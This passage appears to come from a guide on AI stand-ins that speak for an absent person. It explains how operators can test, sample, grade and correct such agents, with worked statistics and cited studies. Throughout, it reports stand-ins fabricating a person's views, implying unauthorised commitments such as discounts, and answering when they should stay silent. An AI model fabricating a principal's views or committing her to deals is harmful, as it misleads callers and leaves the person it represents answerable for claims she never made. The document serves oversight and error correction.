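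Having owners approve deals first may take less time than people fear. Anthropic's 186 deals had 372 sides, so each person would have made between five and six decisions on average in a week, and the man with the snowboard would presumably have said no. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend running agents without such checks in the real world. The delay is harder to accept on the telephone, where a customer has to wait for an answer.

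Approving emails also doesn't undo what the stand-in has already said aloud. A private limit on the stand-in's authority may not bind a caller who couldn't have known about it, so Keller has to state hers: "I can tell you what we've offered before and pass on your request, but only Maria can agree to a discount, and she'll do it in writing." A caller who has heard that can hardly claim that "Yes, of course" committed Keller to a discount. The software should play the statement as a fixed recording at the start of the call and whenever price comes up, rather than rely on the model to produce it.

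## How errors are noticed, measured and corrected

An employee wants a second designer on his team and asks Maria Keller's AI stand-in whether she would pay for one. "I'd rather we used freelancers," it replies. This surprises him because Keller praised the design team last week. He doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, but he has to decide whether to drop the request.

### Three explanations for a doubtful answer

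In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) use the term "twin agent" for an AI system that represents a colleague's knowledge and views in her absence. They chose "twin" because twins resemble each other without being the same person. They propose that the agent should never impersonate the colleague or commit her to anything.

They argue that when someone doubts such an agent, there are three possible explanations. First, the agent's picture of the person may be incomplete or wrong. For example, Keller's record might contain an old memo in favour of freelancers but nothing from the meeting where she changed her mind. Second, the listener may not know the person's view. Keller may like the design team and still prefer freelancers for extra work. Third, the model may have failed, through fabrication, sycophancy or drift. For example, the record might contain nothing about designers,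 in which case the model has given a typical answer for a cost-conscious executive.

The employee hears the same sentence in all three cases. The explanations can also overlap, because a gap in the record is often what leads the model to invent something.

Andersson and Elmqvist claim that colleagues can't learn when a twin agent is likely to be wrong. People work well with an AI system once they know when it tends to fail, which they learn by finding out when it was wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that Keller's colleagues never find out, because they have no independent access to her views. The claim comes from design discussions about a simulated workplace that was still being built, and the researchers present no data from users.

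People who use these agents can sometimes check their answers. The employee can ask Keller whether her stand-in was right. Anyone could use the parliamentary record to check what the replica of the MP Mark Sewards said about a welfare vote. A caller can also ask the same question again in a new conversation. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for one man, so at least two had to be wrong. Three identical answers would not have proved it right, however. Over several months, Keller's staff could learn that her stand-in is dependable on prices and poor on hiring.

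But they would learn slowly and from a biased sample, because people check answers that sound odd and have no reason to check plausible errors. If the employee hears 20 wrong answers in a year, doubts four and asks Keller about two, he learns of only two errors. Asking can also be socially awkward, because questioning the stand-in can look like questioning Keller. And if everyone checked every answer with her, she would end up answering all the questions herself.

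### What listeners notice

*Conversational Agents on Your Behalf* (Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara, 2025) tested whether people notice when software takes over a voice call. In each of 18 pairs, one participant, the user, questioned the other about fictional students while secretly doing sums. The user handled one five-minute conversation alone, left another entirely to an agent, and shared a third with it. The agent replayed clips of the user's speech from a practice session, so it could choose an unsuitable sentence but not compose a new one.

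Only three partners suspected automation. Two of them knew about the research team's work, and the third had noticed a series of irrelevant replies. Even after the researchers explained the experiment, only 10 of the 18 identified the conversation the agent had handled alone, and 5 identified the shared one. Guessing would have produced about 6 correct answers for each.

Partners often explained away the agent's mistakes. When it repeated a question, some assumed they had been unclear and answered again. One took an abrupt change of subject to mean that the user had heard enough. After learning about the agent, another partner wrongly blamed it when a user who hadn't heard the answer repeated a question.

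These partners had no reason to expect a stand-in, and people who know they are talking to one would probably be more suspicious. The agent also mostly asked questions, so it had few chances to misstate anything. Still, an operator shouldn't take a lack of complaints as evidence that the answers are right.

### What people will accept

For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about AI clones of managers. The clones were imagined, so the stories are evidence of what people hope and fear, not of how they behave with a real one.

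Participants expected workers to trust a clone as much as they already trusted the manager. One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic agent because they would be talking to someone they knew. This trust depends on the clone reflecting what the manager thinks, and workers worried about not knowing whether a message came from the manager or the clone. Managers and workers both feared being blamed for the clone's errors. In one manager's story, he returns and is held responsible for things his clone said. One worker expected to be blamed if she followed a clone's advice and it went wrong.

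Participants also disagreed about which conversations a clone could take over. A vice-president called onboarding sessions repetitive and entirely replaceable, but a worker early in her career wanted a real person for those sessions. Another worker asked why he should respect a manager who couldn't be bothered to work with him. Some participants wanted workers to have a protected right to request a human-only meeting.

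A straw poll on LinkedIn gives a similar impression. Carr's *Will AI Zuckerberg help employees feel more connected?* reports that 3 per cent of respondents thought an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel more connected, and 68 per cent thought less. The respondents chose to take part and Carr gives no sample size, so the percentages are weak evidence.

Lou Shipley's Harvard students and the potential customers of software executive Adam Dorrell had AI stand-ins available but still wanted the men themselves. Dara Ladjevardian of Delphi told The New York Times that it is misguided to think of such stand-ins as substitutes for meeting someone, according to The Star. The popularity of Lennybot, the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's Delphi bot, gives Ladjevardian's view some support. Most of its users probably had little chance of reaching Rachitsky, whereas a student can reasonably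 expect to meet her teacher.

Popularity is a poor measure of reliability, because Shipley's students could have turned down an accurate stand-in and Lennybot's users could be happy with wrong advice.

### Four groups of questions

Operators of stand-ins therefore have to look for errors deliberately. A useful test has four groups of questions, because a stand-in can do well on one group and badly on another.

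| Questions | Example for Keller | What to measure | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered in the record | "Why did we cancel Lisbon?" | Share answered correctly, share wrongly refused | Staff with the document in front of them |
| Absent from the record | "Whom did you consult about it?" | Share fabricated, share referred to Keller | Staff who have searched the record, and Keller for her opinions |
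| Off-topic | "Will you write me a dating profile?" | Share answered | Anyone with the written rules, and Keller for borderline cases |
| Requests for commitments | "So we'll get the 10 per cent?" | Share in which a caller could hear a yes | Someone who knows what Keller has authorised, and an outsider |

For questions whose answers are in the record, testers should measure both how often the stand-in answers wrongly and how often it refuses, because a stand-in that refuses every question never gives a wrong answer. Some of these questions should be about decisions that have changed, such as the one on the Lisbon office, to test whether the stand-in can handle outdated documents.

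Staff can remove documents from a copy of the record to create questions that the copy doesn't answer. If they take out the June email about Lisbon and everything that repeats it, then ask why Keller cancelled the office, they know both that the answer is missing and what it was. A correct guess should still count as a failure, because the stand-in may guess wrong next time. If a question is about Keller's opinion, she should write down her own answer before she sees the stand-in's, as in a test of fidelity.

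For commitments, the grader has to consider how a customer would understand the answer. Someone who knows that Keller never allows discounts may read "I'd say so" as politeness when an outsider might take it as a promise. The tester should also ask more than once, because callers who want a discount ask repeatedly. Results for commitments should be reported separately, because one promise can cost Keller €20,000 but would barely change an average that includes hundreds of harmless answers.

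### Letting software grade

Another language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but its judgments need checking. *MeetBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for meeting assistants, found a correlation of 0.71 between an automatic grader's scores and human ones, and 0.78 after recalibration.

Even a grader that is right 95 per cent of the time measures rare failures poorly. Suppose 300 replies include three bad ones. The grader will probably flag all three, but it will also flag about 15 of the 297 good replies. With 18 replies flagged, the failure rate would appear to be 6 per cent when it is really 1 per cent.

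It's better to use the grader to choose which replies a person reads. Keller's staff would then read 18 replies instead of 300. They should also read a random sample of the replies the grader passed, because automatic graders, including the one Liu and colleagues used, miss errors too.

### Tests in meetings

In a meeting, a stand-in also has to decide whether to speak. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (*MEETING DELEGATE*, 2025) built a benchmark for this from the transcripts of 61 real project meetings. They cut each transcript just before a participant spoke, gave a model the conversation so far and a briefing on that participant's aims and information, and compared its reply with what the person had said. They made 846 such cases. In another 294, the model represented someone who wasn't involved in the exchange, so the correct response was silence.

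GPT-4 and GPT-4o spoke in 70 to 80 per cent of the cases where they should have, and stayed silent in about the same share of the cases that called for silence. At that rate, a delegate answers for somebody else in at least one in five of the cases where it should stay silent. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more cautious, staying silent in about 90 per cent of those cases, but it often failed to speak when it should have.

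About 60 per cent of replies contained at least one of the main points the person had made. About 5 per cent of the content was fabricated, about 30 per cent was irrelevant material from other parts of the briefing, and 10 to 30 per cent was repeated from earlier in the meeting.

GPT-4o responded to 94.3 per cent of direct cues when the participant's name was correct. In a separate set of 122 cases, the researchers replaced the name with a similar-sounding word, much as speech software might turn "Jisen" into "Jason", and GPT-4o responded to only 68 per cent.

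The low fabrication figure makes the models look more reliable than they are. GPT-4 compiled each briefing from what the participant said in the same meeting, so the briefing often contained the material for a good reply. Keller would have to write her briefing beforehand, without knowing what people would ask. The benchmark therefore mostly tests questions that the record answers. The researchers also tried a prototype in a live meeting, but the human participants followed a script, and GPT-4o, the fastest model, took about five seconds to respond.

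*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make delegates less hesitant. The study replayed 137 recorded meetings in which four people played a team designing a remote control, and checked whether a delegate standing in for one member would make the points that member had made. With only a prompt and the transcript, GPT-4o stayed silent at 51.4 per cent of the opportunities to make those points. The study's system added running notes on the topic, decisions, open questions, each person's position, the points already covered and whose turn it was to speak. Silence fell to 2.5 per cent, and the share of points that the delegate made in time rose from 26.1 to 52.2 per cent. Giving the model more of the transcript did not have the same effect.

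The same figures imply that the delegate spoke without making the person's point in about 45 per cent of cases, up from about 22 per cent. Few of these attempts contained fabrications (the researchers put the rate at 0.6 per cent), and many were near misses. A near miss does little harm in a design discussion, but silence is safer if somebody asks Keller's stand-in to approve a budget. The replays also leave out other people's reactions, since nobody in the room could object to the delegate's remarks or ask it to explain them.

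### Three hundred clean conversations

Suppose Keller's staff hold 300 test conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^300.

A stand-in that fails in 1 per cent of conversations has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of getting through a 300-conversation test without a failure. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

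The true rate may be far below that limit, but the test can't show that. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, so a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about one failure a day. Rachitsky would need about 9,000 test conversations without a failure to be similarly confident that a stand-in with that much traffic fails no more than once a month.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. If Keller's staff ask 30 questions in ten wordings each, the results for each question will probably be similar, and the limit could be closer to 3/30, or 10 per cent. If they divide 300 independent conversations equally among the four groups, only 75 will be requests for commitments. Even if the agent handles all 75 correctly, its failure rate on such requests could be as high as 4 per cent.

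A single failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent. After fixing the cause, the staff need new questions for the next test, because a stand-in repaired until it passes one set may have improved only on that set.

### Test questions and real ones

The mix of questions affects the result as well. Assume that a stand-in fails on 1 per cent of questions answered in the record, 10 per cent of those absent from it, 2 per cent of off-topic questions and 5 per cent of requests for commitments. A test with equal groups gives an average of 4.5 per cent. If real callers ask the four kinds in proportions of 80, 12, 5 and 3 per cent, the rate they experience is

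0.80 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.03 × 5 = 2.25 per cent.

If journalists find the line and the proportions change to 20, 40, 30 and 10, the rate rises to 5.3 per cent, even though the stand-in is the same. Keller's staff should therefore keep the four results separate and combine them only when they know what people are asking.

Real callers also word their questions differently from staff who test the agent. Staff know what the record contains and tend to use its vocabulary. They type clear questions, while callers mumble, change their minds halfway through a sentence and refer to "the thing from last week". A tester usually stops when she has her answer, but a sympathetic caller may keep talking and lead the agent to make up one thing after another, as a therapist did with Evan Ratliff's phone agent.

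Before the stand-in is in use, people who have never seen the record can phone the stand-in and ask whatever they would ask Keller. Once it is in use, staff can take test questions from actual calls, with names and private details removed. Staff should run some tests over the real telephone line, because typed tests miss every error that begins with a misheard word.

### Showing where an answer came from

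Andersson and Elmqvist suggest showing listeners the document behind an answer. This would help the employee who wanted a designer. If the source is a three-year-old memo, he can suspect that the stand-in's information about Keller is out of date. If it is an email from last week, he has probably learnt something about Keller. If the stand-in can show no source, he has good reason to suspect the model made the answer up.

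Voice calls need a different arrangement because callers don't want to hear file names read aloud. The speech agent's prompt in *Jarvis* (2026) instructs the model to list the sentences it used in a separate field and keep reference marks out of the spoken text. Keller's stand-in could do the same and send the employee the passage after the call.

Showing callers the source passages adds little work, because retrieval has already found them. But callers may not read them. Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot despite a link to the right page. A model can also cite a passage that doesn't support its answer, so graders should check each answer against the passage it cites. Keller would have to decide which documents callers may see, since the best source for an answer might be a confidential memo.

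The same researchers also propose distinguishing what the agent infers from what the person wrote. For example, "Maria wrote in June that she prefers freelancers" is a report, whereas "Maria would probably prefer freelancers" is a guess. Similarly, a manager in the workshops was comfortable with a clone that clarified existing material but uneasy about one that created new responses.

Leaving the model to apply these labels is risky, because a model that invents a view can also invent a quotation. Ordinary software can check whether quoted words appear in the record and block the quotation if they don't, but it can't check a paraphrase as easily. The labels also make the stand-in sound less like Keller, who would never describe her own views as probable. That seems acceptable when someone is about to act on the answer.

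Andersson and Elmqvist did not test either proposal with users. Both are easy enough to try, but other checks are still needed.

### Referring questions to the person

Abstention has better support, because it prevents a wrong answer rather than helping the caller spot one. A builder can also choose a model that abstains readily. But abstention takes up Keller's time. If her stand-in had 100 conversations a day and passed one in ten to her, she would spend 20 minutes a day on them at two minutes each.

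Maria can reduce how often the stand-in has to check with her by adding each reply to the record, so that the next person with the same question gets an answer. But if she takes a week to reply to the employee about his designer, he will stop accepting "I'll check with Maria" and press the stand-in for a guess.

A caller who doubts an answer should also be able to refer it to the person the agent speaks for. A "check this with Maria" button could send her the exchange, so the employee wouldn't have to write a message questioning her judgment. Andersson and Elmqvist call for this kind of easy route back to the real person, since people may otherwise keep their doubts to themselves for fear of the social consequences.

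### Reading transcripts

Supervising an agent while it talks can use up the time the agent was meant to save. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, users who could listen in and interrupt the agent solved 36 per cent fewer sums than those who left it alone, and did no better than when they did all the talking themselves. Many felt they had to follow the conversation closely in case the agent misrepresented them. They were using it for the first time and might have relaxed with practice.

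Reading every transcript afterwards, as Mark Sewards did, is easier to schedule, but 100 conversations a day would still take five hours to read at three minutes each.

Reading a random sample takes much less work. Ten transcripts a day take half an hour and add up to 300 in a month. If none of them contains a failure, the rule of three gives the same limit of about 1 per cent, this time for real conversations. The sample measures the error rate but misses about nine failures in ten. Software can find some of the others by searching every transcript for prices, dates and phrases such as "I promise", and sending the matches to a person to read.

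Complaints are no substitute for measuring errors directly. If 1 per cent of 100 daily conversations go wrong and one in 20 affected callers complains, Keller will hear, on average, about only one of the 20 failures that occur every 20 days.

Reviewers need to see the passages the agent retrieved as well as the conversation. An invented answer about freelancers will sound just as plausible to a reviewer who has only the transcript as it did to the caller.

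### Correcting what people heard

When a reviewer finds an error, correcting the record helps only future callers. Someone also has to tell the people who already heard the error, which requires a way to contact them. An AI agent on an anonymous phone line should therefore ask for a name and number before it discusses anything a caller might act on.

Correcting an error also requires a log of each conversation, including the retrieved passages, the instructions and the model version. The log helps Keller's staff work out whether the record was incomplete or the model failed, which the employee could not do from outside. They can then search it for other callers who received the same answer, and there may be dozens if the mistake came from an old memo.

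The correction should come from Keller or her staff and state what the stand-in got wrong, what the right answer is, and what she will do for anyone who relied on the wrong one. It should go out before more people act on the mistake, as some of Cursor's users did. A written correction also protects the worker who followed the stand-in's advice in good faith and fears being blamed.

Staff should add the failed question to the test and repeat the whole test after every change, even a minor prompt change, since such changes affected results in Zhang's experiments. When they switch to a new base model, they should also restart the count of clean conversations.

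Some errors leave no visible sign, so nobody complains about them. If Keller would have paid for the designer, her stand-in gave the wrong answer, but the employee believed it and has already dropped his request, so she will have to raise the subject with him.
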